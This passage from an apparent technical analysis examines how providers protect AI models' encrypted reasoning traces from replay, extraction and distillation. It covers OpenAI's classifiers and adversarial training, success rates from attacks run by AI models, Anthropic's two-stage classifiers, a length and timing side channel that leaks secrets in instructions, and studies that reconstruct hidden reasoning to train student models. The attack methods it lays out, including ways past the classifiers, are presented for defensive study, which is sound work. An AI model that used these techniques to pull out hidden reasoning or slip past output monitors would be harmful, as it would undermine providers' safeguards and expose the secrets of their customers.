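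The provider could make the ban on reusing blocks workable by replacing every block at every turn. It would accept each old block once, encrypt the same reasoning again with a new nonce, and return the new version. In a session of 47 requests that each produce one block, the server would send 1 + 2 + … + 47 = 1,128 blocks instead of 47. If a response were lost in transit, the customer would have only used blocks and no replacements.

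A looser version of P4 would accept a block any number of times in its own conversation and never in another. This would work, but binding blocks to the account and conversation already achieves it without a list of used blocks. P4's literal ban would add only a limit on how often Alice may continue from the same point, and rate limits can do that with less damage.

### What the provider has to remember

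One reason to use encrypted blocks is that they work for customers with zero data retention. A defence that needs stored conversations would defeat much of that purpose, but most of the checks need very little stored data.

| Check | What the provider keeps between requests |
|---|---|
| Account identifier | The encryption key |
| Per-user key | A master key, or one key for each account |
| Hash of the preceding conversation | The encryption key, since the customer sends the conversation |
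| Model isolation | A list of which models may read which blocks |
| Merkle tree | One or a few hashes for each session, unless the customer carries them |
| Ban on accepting a block twice | A hash of every used block, for as long as the block would otherwise work |
| Revocation | A list of revoked blocks or keys |
| Leak monitoring | Some reasoning to compare with published text |

Even hashes record that a customer was active, and whether a particular zero data retention contract allows that is a legal question. Leak monitoring is the one measure that is hard to combine with zero data retention. If a customer reports that a passage of its model's reasoning has appeared online, the provider has no copy to compare it with. The provider can check the report only if the customer still has the block and sends it in.

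A list of used blocks would take up little space. At 100 million blocks a day and 32 bytes each, it would grow by 3.2 gigabytes a day, a tiny fraction of what the reasoning itself would take up. But every data centre would need the same up-to-date list, which is difficult to maintain. If two of them received the same block at the same moment, both might accept it.

### Nonces

All of these checks depend on the authentication tag, which is secure only if the server never uses the same nonce twice with the same key. In AES-GCM, one of the two ciphers that Anthropic's blocks may use, a repeated nonce can let an attacker forge tags. The attacker could then produce a block with any account, conversation or model in its associated data, and it would pass every check.

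Panfilov and colleagues recommend that the server draw each nonce from a secure random number generator and make sure that it is new before issuing the block. For AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, the danger is repetition, although they list the problem under "nonce predictability". A simple counter is predictable but safe, as long as no two servers use the same range of numbers. It may also be easier, since checking every random nonce against all earlier ones would need another shared list. Predictability does matter for the cipher mode in Fernet, the format that Green suspected OpenAI of using.

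Separate keys help here too, because a nonce that occurs once in Alice's blocks and once in Bob's does no harm if their keys differ. The earlier estimate for 2³² random 12-byte nonces under one key was a chance of about one in nine billion, or 2⁻³³. If the same number of blocks were spread evenly over 2²⁰ accounts, roughly a million, each key would cover 2¹² blocks. The chance of a harmful repeat anywhere would then be about

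2²⁰ × (2¹²)² / 2⁹⁷ = 2⁻⁵³,

or a million times smaller.

A fresh nonce does not prevent replay. The nonce is part of the block, so anyone who copies the block also copies the nonce, and the tag still matches.

### Revoking a block

Even if a block passes the automatic binding checks, the provider can revoke it. Panfilov and colleagues suggest invalidating either the block's identifier or its key after suspicious replays, and expect that users would hardly notice.

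That holds if the provider revokes individual blocks or one account's key, but not if it revokes a key that all customers share. Revoking Alice's account key makes sense if someone has stolen her stored sessions and nobody knows exactly which blocks they contained.

Revocation can also harm legitimate users. Suppose Bob and a hundred others submit Alice's published block. Revoking it would interrupt Alice's work, though she did nothing unusual. If blocks are bound to accounts, these attempts fail anyway, so the provider has no reason to revoke the block. Honest branching can look like an attack, since it too sends the same block in several different conversations. Revocation is best kept for blocks the provider knows to be stolen.

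### The migration period

Panfilov and colleagues recommend that the provider accept both old and new blocks for a limited time. During that time, strangers can still replay the old ones. But the provider can stop issuing old blocks on the first day so that their number can't grow, and the server can recognise them by a version number or key identifier covered by the authentication tag.

The provider could also limit how old blocks can be used in the meantime. For instance, it could let only the model that produced them read them, which would keep them away from the weakest decoders. Customers who wanted to change models would first have to exchange their blocks for new ones.

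The exchange is the riskiest step because it binds the reasoning to whichever account requests it. If Bob passes off Alice's session as his own, he receives a valid block bound to his account, which will pass the account check long after the migration ends. This is worse than accepting the old block once, so the provider should refuse the exchange when ownership is in doubt, even if some rightful owners lose their old reasoning.

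Only customers who exchange their stored blocks in time and can prove that the sessions are theirs would get the "zero-break migration path" promised in the paper's summary of the proposal.

Anthropic has phased in Fable 5.1's check on earlier messages by account rather than by block, and the check is optional for older accounts so that existing customers don't have to rewrite their software. But an optional check does little to stop account holders who are trying to extract reasoning, because they have no reason to turn it on.

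### The account holder's own block

With all the checks in place, Alice can publish a log and strangers can't get its hidden contents decrypted, as long as her credentials are safe. Binding blocks to accounts therefore almost completely protects the personal data and passwords hidden in published logs. It doesn't require storing conversations, and it mainly inconveniences people who share work between accounts.

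The provider also wants to hide the reasoning from Alice herself, but the server has to decrypt the block when she continues her own conversation with the original model, because the account, conversation and model are all correct. Panfilov and colleagues regard this as a structural limit that no change to the encryption can remove.

GPT-6.2 Astra ties blocks to their history, but in OpenAI's own tests, attacking models still recovered reasoning from an earlier question in 0.2% of attempts and from the current question in 0.9%, 日本時事新聞 reports. Binding can't affect the second figure, because a model can reveal its current reasoning before the customer has returned any block. In both cases the model can read the reasoning as plain text, and Alice can ask it to write that text down.

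## Leaks through the model itself

Whatever the model writes after reading the trace goes back to Alice, so even a correctly encrypted and bound block can leak through the output. The operators whose campaign OpenAI disrupted targeted this stage. OpenAI says they "manipulated model interactions" without compromising any database.

Customers need some of the model's reasoning in its answers, so a provider can't simply stop the model from repeating it. In the example from OpenAI's guide, a programmer asks the model to fix a bug and explain the change, and a good explanation will repeat part of the trace. Some leaks are also accidental. The open-weight models that Tommaso Green and colleagues tested sometimes continued reasoning in their answers.

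### Current and earlier reasoning

A model can leak the reasoning it produces for the current request before there is any block to encrypt or bind. The provider can then only influence what the model writes or check the output before sending it.

A model can also leak reasoning from earlier requests, which it receives in returned blocks or from the provider's storage. The provider can also defend against this kind of leak by keeping the old reasoning away from the model. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) reports that Xint found another leak after the August fixes, this time through OpenAI's compaction feature, and that OpenAI fixed the leak on 23 October 2026.

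The boundary between current and earlier reasoning is less clear for agents. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) divides reasoning by request, while 日本時事新聞 divides it by question. An agent can make dozens of requests while working on one question, because each tool result arrives in a new request. After the first tool call, the reasoning that preceded it is therefore earlier reasoning if divided by request, but current reasoning if divided by question. OpenAI's test results differ for current and earlier reasoning, so how they apply to agents depends on which definition the company used.

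### The defences OpenAI described

In November 2026, OpenAI described several defences that apply to individual requests and responses. Each relies on different evidence, so each misses different cases.

#### Training the model to decline

OpenAI trains its models to recognise and decline questions meant to draw out their reasoning. 日本時事新聞 reports that the training uses attacks that succeeded in the past, a method known as adversarial training, and that OpenAI also tries to keep the model willing to answer ordinary requests for an explanation.

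The model reads the whole conversation, so it can learn to consider the purpose of a request as well as its wording. But training only makes the model more likely to decline, and it may still comply with a request unlike those it was trained on. An attack also has to succeed at least once, in a test or in real use, before OpenAI can add it to the training data. And training one model does not stop a weaker model that can read the same trace from revealing it.

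#### Checking requests and answers

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case suspicious and harmless. OpenAI uses one classifier to look for extraction attempts in the input and another to look for leaked reasoning in the output.

The input classifier can stop a request before the model writes anything, but the request may not reveal the customer's purpose. A student learning a method and a company collecting training data may both ask for a detailed explanation. Blocking such requests will annoy the student, but allowing them will let some extraction attempts through.

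The output classifier depends less on how the customer worded the request. The provider also has the original trace, so it could compare the answer with it directly, although 日本時事新聞 does not mention whether OpenAI does this. The comparison is difficult because a legitimate answer can share long passages with the trace, as when a model drafts a function in its reasoning and then gives the finished function as its answer. A test for long identical passages would block this answer but miss a close paraphrase of the reasoning. A looser test would catch the paraphrase but also block many good explanations.

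A paraphrase of the hidden reasoning may be enough for distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a defence is likely to be ineffective if it leaks enough information to reconstruct approximate traces.

#### Checking tool calls

When a model uses a tool, it sends values called arguments, such as a city name for a weather report. Reasoning could end up in the arguments but not the answer, so a classifier that checked only answers would miss it. According to O'Shei, OpenAI's output classifiers now scan the arguments before the customer receives them.

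This check should work well for tools with short, predictable arguments, because a paragraph of reasoning in place of a city's name is easy to notice. It is harder to apply to coding agents, whose tool arguments include whole files, code comments, and instructions for other agents, all of which may legitimately contain plans and explanations. The classifier has to label a paragraph about why a function fails as either a useful comment or part of the trace, when it could often be both.

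#### Dropping reasoning after an edit

The history check in the GPT-6.2 models, which discards reasoning after a changed message, also protects against leaks through the model. O'Shei explains that without this check, a customer could rewrite an earlier message and have the model unpack its old reasoning "under modified framing".

Unlike the classifiers, this check does not depend on what a text means, so it is hard to fool. But it misses extraction attempts that the customer puts in a new message at the end, leaving the history unchanged.

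#### Using the defences together

Three defences that each let through 10% of attempts would together let through 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if they failed independently. In practice, their failures are probably related, so the combined rate will be higher. For example, a request that closely resembles an honest question may get past both the input classifier and the model's training for the same reason. The published results cover the defences as a whole and don't show how much each contributes.

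All these checks also cover one request and response at a time, so the provider needs separate monitoring to detect patterns that appear only across many accounts.

### OpenAI's extraction test

OpenAI tested the defences by having AI models attack them. According to 日本時事新聞, it used six attacking models, gave them only the information an outside user would see, and let them adapt their attacks to the replies. This is a more demanding test than a fixed list of old attacks, because the model being tested may have been trained on those attacks.

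日本時事新聞 and webindia123 report the same average success rates:

| Reasoning the attacker tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The first column may be more surprising, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after it had fixed the replay attack, yet the attacking models recovered earlier reasoning in more than half of their attempts. The August fixes had stopped one way of using a weaker model to read the trace, but had evidently done much less to stop a leading model from revealing its own reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues had used weak decoders because they thought the strongest models were better protected. That may have been true of the models they tested, but these figures suggest that a persistent attacker didn't always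 need a weak decoder.

The success rate for earlier reasoning fell by a factor of about 270 and the rate for current reasoning by a factor of about 25, so current reasoning went from being the harder target to the easier one. This is probably because some of the new defences, such as dropping reasoning after an edit, affect only earlier reasoning. The test cannot confirm this, because the two columns differ in both the model and the defences. OpenAI has begun adding some of the improved defences to GPT-6 Astra, and testing that combination would help separate the two effects.

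Neither news report defines what OpenAI counted as a success. OpenAI can judge success better than Panfilov and colleagues could, because it can compare the attacker's text with the real trace, while they could compare only the lengths. But the rate depends on how close a match the company required. If only a near-exact copy of the whole trace counted, the remaining 99.8% of attempts could include long extracts and useful paraphrases. If one leaked sentence counted, the figures would be more reassuring than they look.

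The reports don't give the number of attempts either. If two attempts out of 1,000 succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.02% and 0.7%. If 200 out of 100,000 succeeded, it would probably be between 0.17% and 0.23%.

The large fall is still good evidence that extraction became harder, because the same attackers had done well against the older model. However, OpenAI was testing its own system, and the six AI models used as attackers may miss attacks that a determined person would try.

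### Many attempts at a low rate

An attacker doesn't have to stop after one failure. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and suppose for now that the attempts are independent. Then the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

the expected number of successes is *np*, and an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average for each success. OpenAI's rates give these results:

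| Model and target | Average attempts per success | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | Expected successes in 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, earlier reasoning | 1.9 | Almost 100% | 2,700 |
| GPT-6 Astra, current reasoning | 4.4 | Almost 100% | 1,145 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, earlier reasoning | 500 | 18% | 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, current reasoning | 111 | 60% | 45 |

The new defences greatly hinder the start-up that wants several thousand traces to train a model. If it tries once on each of 5,000 questions, it gets 45 traces of current reasoning instead of 1,145. Getting all 5,000 would take about 550,000 attempts, which would be expensive and hard to hide.

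Someone who wants a single secret is in a better position, because one success is enough. A company might give its customer service model confidential instructions about when to offer a refund, and the model might go over them in its reasoning. At a success rate of 0.9%, a user who made 77 attempts would have a better than even chance of extracting them.

These calculations treat every attempt as equally likely to succeed, but real attempts vary. A few methods may account for most of the successes, and an attacker who finds one can reuse it and do far better than the average until the provider notices. The average also combines six attacking models. If each made the same number of attempts, one could have succeeded 1.2% of the time on earlier reasoning, or 5.4% on current reasoning, while the other five always failed. A provider should therefore care more about the best attacker's success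 rate than about the average.

If the successes instead came from a few unusual questions, the table overstates the danger, because repeating the attempt on other questions might never work.

日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI recommends other developers keep a record of successful attacks and retry them whenever they update their defences. This is sensible, since a change that improves the defences on average can still reopen an old weakness.

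### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. The company measures this data by "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

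In OpenAI's tests, the success rate of attempts fell by 99.6% for earlier reasoning and 96% for current reasoning. Anthropic's figure isn't directly comparable, because it is an estimate of how much reasoning real distillers obtained, which also depends on how many attempts they made. If account bans halved the number of attempts and classifiers cut the success rate by 80%, the total would fall by 90%.

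An estimate from real traffic covers the methods that distillers actually use, but unlike a test, it can count only the extraction that Anthropic recognises. If some distillers found a method that Anthropic didn't notice, the measured total would fall while the true total might not. According to 日本時事新聞, the figure is for Anthropic's own platform, so it may leave out Claude use through other companies' clouds.

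#### Two-stage classifiers

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, describes Anthropic's main defence against extraction as a two-stage classifier that wrongly stops fewer than 0.1% of requests. Anthropic had already used two stages against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safety training. In that system, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a first stage that needs little compute examines the model's internal activity during every exchange. It passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which reads both the customer's messages and the model's replies. It is unclear whether the classifier for reasoning extraction works in exactly the same way.

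The arrangement saves money because the expensive classifier runs on only a small part of the traffic. It also reduces false alarms. If the first stage flags 2% of honest requests and the second confirms 4% of those, the provider stops 0.08% of honest requests. But an attempt gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage misses 10% of the attempts that reach it, the two together miss 19%.

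Even a 0.1% false alarm rate adds up for honest customers. If each request in a 47-request session has a 0.1% chance of being stopped by mistake, there is a 4.6% chance that at least one will be. An agent stopped in the middle of a long task may not recover easily. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's November account gives no false alarm rate, so we can't tell how much its improvement disrupted honest users.

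The five models named as having the new classifier include Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. None is a Haiku model, although the list may be incomplete. Since Haiku 4.5 was used to decode Claude's reasoning in July, Anthropic's smallest models need the protection at least as much as its largest.

#### Charging for failed attempts

许 reports that Anthropic also sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and that since 24 September 2026 it has charged for requests that a safeguard stops, provided that the safeguard's false alarm rate is below 0.1%.

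This matters because a low success rate doesn't by itself make extraction expensive. If failures are free, an attacker needs only time and accounts. If every attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a trace is *c*/*p*. At OpenAI's success rates for current reasoning, an attacker who paid 10 cents per attempt would have paid about 44 cents for each trace from GPT-6 Astra and would pay about $11 for one from GPT-6.2 Astra. That could make a large collection of traces unaffordable, but it would hardly deter someone who wants one valuable secret. Honest customers whose requests are stopped by mistake also have to pay.

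### What length and timing reveal

A model can reveal a secret without repeating any of its reasoning, because the amount of reasoning may depend on the secret. Cryptographers call such indirect evidence a side channel. A classic example is a program that takes slightly longer to reject a password when the first few characters are right.

Matthew Green tested the idea on reasoning models in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. The model's instructions contained a secret and strictly forbade disclosing it. Green's task required much longer reasoning if a particular bit of the secret was 1 than if it was 0. The visible answer was the same in both cases, so the model followed its instructions, but the length of its reasoning differed.

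Green measured this difference in 80 trials on a single byte, ten for each bit. The signal appears in the size of the encrypted block and in the number of reasoning tokens the API reports. Green found a very similar signal in the model's response time. Response time is the most worrying of the three because someone using an ordinary chat application can measure it without access to the API or the encrypted blocks.

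Reasoning length varies between runs of the same task, so a single trial may give the wrong answer. Repeating the trial largely solves this. If one trial identifies a bit correctly 80% of the time, the majority of nine trials will be right about 98% of the time. The chance of getting all eight bits of a byte right then rises from 17% to about 85%.

The method is slow, however. At 80 trials per byte, a 20-character password would take 1,600 requests, and a reasoning trace of 40 kilobytes would take more than three million. The secret also has to stay the same throughout. The side channel is therefore a possible threat to short, fixed secrets in an application's instructions, but it is of little use for distillation.

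Green's experiment was artificial, with a task chosen to make the difference as large as possible. Green also tried to recover the companies' own hidden instructions for their models, but failed. Green concluded that the GPT-5 and Claude models have no such instructions when used through the API, although both readily invent plausible ones. Green did not try the companies' chat websites, where such instructions exist.

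#### Why encryption does not help

Encryption does not hide the approximate length of a trace. A provider could hide some differences in length by padding traces with meaningless data before encryption. For example, if it padded every trace to the next power of two, traces of 600 and 1,000 tokens would take up the same space, but a trace of 20,000 tokens would still produce a much larger block. Padding every trace to the maximum length would stop the block's size from revealing the trace's length, but short traces would need many times more storage and bandwidth.

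Even then, an attacker could see the token count and the response time. Customers pay for reasoning tokens, so hiding or rounding the count would make their bills harder to check. To hide the timing, the provider would have to delay quick answers until they took as long as slow ones. Binding and per-user keys don't stop these leaks, because the attacker never needs to decrypt a block or use it in another conversation.

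Green suggests that models may have to check whether they should think about a request before they start reasoning, but points out that this check often itself requires reasoning. A simpler solution for developers is to keep passwords and similar secrets out of the model's instructions. If the model needs to use a password-protected service, the application can hold the password and log in on the model's behalf. The length of the model's reasoning then can't depend on the password, because the model never sees it.

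## What recovered reasoning is worth for training another model

The defences have made traces harder to extract. How much that protects a model depends on what a trace adds to the answers and summaries any customer can collect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts distillation from reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation. Experiments published in 2026 support the view that a student model learns far more from reasoning than from answers, but their results conflict on whether it has to be the teacher's real reasoning.

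### Answer, summary and trace

Suppose a teacher model has to find the largest prime divisor of 2,021. Its output might look like this:

| Output | Text |
|---|---|
| Answer | 47 |
| Summary | I tested some small primes, then switched to a quicker method, found two factors and chose the larger. |
| Trace | Odd, so not 2. Digits add up to 5, so not 3. Doesn't end in 0 or 5. 7 × 288 = 2,016, remainder 5. 11 × 183 = 2,013, remainder 8. This is slow. 2,021 is just under 2,025, which is 45². So 2,021 = 45² − 2² = (45 − 2)(45 + 2) = 43 × 47. Both are prime. The larger is 47. |

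A student trained on only the answer learns to write "47" after this question, which doesn't help it factor 3,599. A student trained on the summary learns that a quicker method exists but not what it is. The trace contains the method and the point where the teacher gave up on a slower one. A student that has learned the method can write 3,599 = 60² − 1² = 59 × 61.

For a question *x* and a target text *y* of *n* tokens, training reduces the student's loss

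*L* = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)],

where *p* is the probability the student gives to the correct next token. The answer "47" contributes one or two terms to this sum, while the trace contributes more than a hundred. Panfilov and colleagues call the trace a "far denser supervision signal". The individual predictions are also easier. Factoring 2,021 in one step is hard for a small model, but subtracting 2 from 45 is not.

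Panfilov and colleagues add that training on answers alone works to some extent. Commercial models also tend to give a worked solution rather than just a number, so the difference is usually smaller than in this example.

### Reconstructing reasoning from visible text

A distiller may not need the real trace. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) used traces from open-weight models to train a model to write plausible reasoning that leads from a question to a known answer. They then collected the answers and reasoning summaries that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini gave to 10,000 questions from OpenThoughts-114k, a public set of mathematics, science and programming problems. Their model filled in the missing reasoning, and they trained a student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the result.

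The student scored 76.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 68.4% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone. The paper's other results make this gain look smaller. JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and mathematics, and LiveCodeBench covers programming.

| What the student learned from | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
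| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Reasoning reconstructed from its answers | 71.8% | 41.6% | 27.7% |
| Reasoning reconstructed from its answers and summaries | 76.0% | 43.7% | 28.9% |
| Real traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

Training on answers alone made the student slightly worse than before, so 2.8 of the 7.6 points come from avoiding that drop. Zhang and colleagues say the student's developers had probably already optimised it for MATH500, which would explain why further training so easily made it worse.

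The last row casts more doubt on the value of the attack. Training the same student on DeepSeek-R1's free traces, without paying for GPT-5.4 mini, gave the same score on JEEBench, a higher one on LiveCodeBench and one 3.8 points lower on MATH500. The MATH500 gap is 19 problems out of 500, which could be chance. With a second student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the free traces were clearly better on MATH500, at 59.6% against 52.4%.

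Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini, and they expect reconstruction to be worthwhile when the closed model is much better than any open one. Their test with a much weaker relative of DeepSeek-R1 gives some evidence for this. A student trained directly on the weak model's traces scored 63.2% on MATH500 and 19.7% on JEEBench. When those traces were used only to teach the reconstruction, the student scored 73.2% and 31.6%. Most of that difference probably came from GPT-5.4 mini, and this result is a better reason to take the attack seriously than the main comparison.

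Training on the summaries ruined the student's performance. In the example that Zhang and colleagues print, the summary lists calculations without carrying them out, so the student may have learned to do the same. But summaries of DeepSeek-R1's traces, which the researchers had made to resemble OpenAI's in length and style, did no such damage, and the cause remains unclear. The summaries did help as clues for reconstructing the reasoning, raising the MATH500 score from 71.8% to 76.0% and the JEEBench score from 41.6% to 43.7%. A provider that stopped showing summaries would therefore hinder this kind of distiller only slightly, while depriving everyone else of something useful.

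More questions also helped. With 15,000 instead of 10,000, the student reached 80.8% on MATH500, though only 44.5% on JEEBench.

### What protecting the exact text achieves

To check the reconstructions' accuracy, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, since its real traces are available for comparison. Reconstructions guided only by the weaker model's traces were 81% as long as the real ones and scored about 53 out of 100 for shared tokens, so they were clearly not copies.

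On JEEBench, these reconstructions raised the student's score from 28.3% to 36.3%, and the real traces raised it to 43.7%. Zhang and colleagues describe the two results as matching, but the reconstructions produced only about half the gain. On MATH500 the scores were almost equal, at 71.8% and 72.2%, but both were close to the untrained student's 71.2%, so that test is little help in comparing the two.

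Training on invented traces can even work better than training on real ones. The student scored 74.4% on MATH500 when trained on the output of a reconstruction model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's own traces, about two points more than when trained on the originals. Real traces contain dead ends, while a model that already has the answer writes a more direct route to it. *TraceForge* (2026) similarly reports that, with the questions and answers held fixed, its synthetic traces beat the teacher's own by 3.7 and 7.1 points. The paper attributes this to students learning best from reasoning in a style familiar to them.

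Encryption, context binding and filters that look for copied passages all protect the wording of a trace. That keeps a password safe, but a distiller wants the method and can rebuild part of it from correct answers, which the provider must give paying customers. Proposals to make visible reasoning hard to imitate have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can ignore such reasoning and work from the answers, while honest users can't follow it.

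### OpenAI's comparison of summaries and full traces

OpenAI argues that the exact text is still worth protecting, and in November 2026 it published a supporting experiment, detailed in 日本時事新聞. The teacher was an Astra-class model working on programming and defensive computer security. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on the reasoning summaries that customers can see and the other on the full traces. It then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct results.

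OpenAI tested the students on two security benchmarks. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components. The scores below are for the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count.

| Benchmark and stage | Summaries | Full traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 points |
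| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 points |

The result reversed when the student models had fewer tokens for reasoning. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, after reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the student trained on full traces scored 13.6%. Perhaps the second student had learned to reason at length, as its teacher did, and ran out of tokens. The reversal does little to protect OpenAI, because anyone who runs their own copy of a model can raise the limit.

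The teacher's work was defensive, but the students' scores on an attack benchmark varied with how much of its reasoning they had seen. OpenAI concludes that enough traces of authorised work can teach skills beyond the original tasks. That is plausible, but the news report omits the starting model's score, so readers cannot tell how much either student gained.

Reinforcement learning also had a larger effect than the choice of training text. It raised the first student's SEC-bench Pro score by 29.1 points, while full traces made a difference of 7.8 points at the end. Hiding the traces evidently left the distiller with a weaker but still useful student.

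The experiment did not include a student model trained on reconstructed reasoning, which would be the student most relevant to OpenAI's argument. If raw summaries are as poor for training as Zhang and colleagues found, a full trace can easily beat them without being much better than a good reconstruction. OpenAI says it will test other students and training methods.

### When stolen reasoning extends what a student can do

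*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a 2026 workshop paper by Javaheri, Britton and colleagues, gives a reason why a distiller might want stolen traces even though reinforcement learning needs no teacher. Distillation was more efficient than reinforcement learning at extending a model's "reasoning boundary", meaning how complex a problem it can solve if it has several attempts. Reinforcement learning did more to improve the model's accuracy on a single attempt.

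A made-up case shows why the boundary matters. Reinforcement learning can reward only solutions that the student finds for itself. Suppose that a student solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and that training allows 16 attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%,

so training will almost never have a correct solution to reward. If training on traces first raises the success rate to 5%, the chance becomes

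1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%.

A single-attempt test would show an improvement of about five points on this problem. That greatly understates how much the student's prospects have improved, because further training can now build on this gain.

The paper explains the difference by calling distillation "mode-covering" and reinforcement learning "mode-seeking". Imitation penalises a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher writes, so the student has to keep many approaches available. Reinforcement learning concentrates on whichever approaches already succeed. A provider should therefore test a defence by letting the distilled student try each problem many times, because a student with poor single-attempt scores may need only one more round of training to reach good ones.

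Javaheri and colleagues went further in September, in the paper that warned about defences leaking approximate traces. They report that a distiller who adds reinforcement learning can improve a model as much with data that current APIs readily provide as with the full hidden traces. If this held generally, such a distiller would gain nothing by recovering the traces.

OpenAI's full-trace student kept a lead of eight to ten points after reinforcement learning, so the two findings appear to conflict. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, and more of it might have closed the gap. It also trained its first student on the summaries themselves, without reconstructing the reasoning behind them. The tasks may also matter, because a worked solution in mathematics shows much of the reasoning behind it, whereas a finished security patch shows little of the search for the fault.

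Exact reasoning traces are probably best seen as a head start, which matters less to a distiller that can do more training afterwards. A large laboratory can make up for poor traces with more reinforcement learning. The start-up with several thousand programming questions has less computing power, so it would benefit more from the real traces.

### The price of 10,000 traces

Panfilov and colleagues estimated that decoding 10,000 traces through Claude Haiku 4.5 would cost about $720. They assumed 12,000 tokens of input and 12,000 of output for each trace, which gives

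10,000 × 12,000 = 120 million tokens in each direction.

Haiku 4.5's standard prices were $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, so the total is

120 × $1 + 120 × $5 = $720,

or 7.2 cents per trace. The arithmetic is right, but it covers only the decoding. The distiller also had to pay the stronger model to do the reasoning in the first place. At an illustrative $25 per million tokens, 120 million tokens of reasoning would cost another $3,000. Only somebody who took the blocks from other people's published logs would avoid this expense. Failed attempts would add to the bill as well, particularly with OpenAI's models, which needed repeated tries.

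The August fixes closed that route, so the $720 price no longer applies. At the illustrative $11 per trace worked out earlier for GPT-6.2 Astra, 10,000 traces would cost about $110,000.

The fixes made the original reasoning, which is the better training material, much more expensive to obtain, but they did not raise the price of reconstructing it. Zhang and colleagues paid $173.28 for GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries to 10,000 questions, less than two cents each, without exploiting a flaw in the API. That figure excludes the computing power for training the reconstruction model, and a leading model would cost more per question than a small one.

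### Whether open models resemble Claude

Panfilov and colleagues used some recovered Claude and GPT reasoning to look for signs that developers of open-weight models had already trained on such text. They focused on Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM-5.2, from Z.ai.

#### The 30-problem test

The researchers took 30 problems, half of them in STEM subjects, from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. For each problem, they had Claude Opus 4.8's visible answer and its decoded reasoning. Kimi-K3 then answered the same problems under two conditions. In one, it reasoned from scratch. In the other, the researchers started its reasoning with the first 1% of Opus 4.8's decoded reasoning, and Kimi-K3 wrote the rest and the whole visible answer. In several of the published examples, this opening was five tokens long.

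They collected up to 100 answers per problem in each condition and measured how many words and short phrases each answer shared with the first 100 tokens of Opus 4.8's answer. The score is the highest overlap in a batch, averaged over batches of different sizes. They ran the same test on Inkling, another open-weight model. As a further control, they gave Kimi-K3 and Inkling openings from each other's reasoning, so that no proprietary text was involved.

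| Model | Source of the opening and of the answer compared | STEM, without and with the opening | Other subjects, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | Opus 4.8 | 0.160 → 0.305 | 0.203 → 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | 0.205 → 0.217 | 0.239 → 0.241 |
| Kimi-K3 | Inkling | 0.337 → 0.359 | 0.263 → 0.272 |
| Inkling | Kimi-K3 | 0.411 → 0.414 | 0.306 → 0.320 |

A few ordinary words, such as "The question asks about a", were enough to move Kimi-K3's answers towards Opus 4.8's on 29 of the 30 problems. After correcting for eight comparisons, only the two changes in the first row are statistically significant.

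The table also contains a reason for caution that Panfilov and colleagues do not discuss. Without the Opus opening, Kimi-K3 resembled Opus 4.8 less than Inkling did. Even with the opening, Kimi-K3's STEM answers were less similar to Opus 4.8's than its ordinary STEM answers were to Inkling's. The test is therefore evidence only that a few words of Claude's reasoning make Kimi-K3 write more like Claude, not that Kimi-K3 generally writes like Claude.

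The shift may have an innocent explanation. In the published examples, Kimi-K3 normally reasons in clipped notes, while Opus 4.8 starts with a full sentence. Starting with a full sentence might move Kimi-K3 into a more conventional style, and its answers would then share more phrases with Opus 4.8's. The Inkling openings rule this out only if they were full sentences too.

#### Probabilities and writing style

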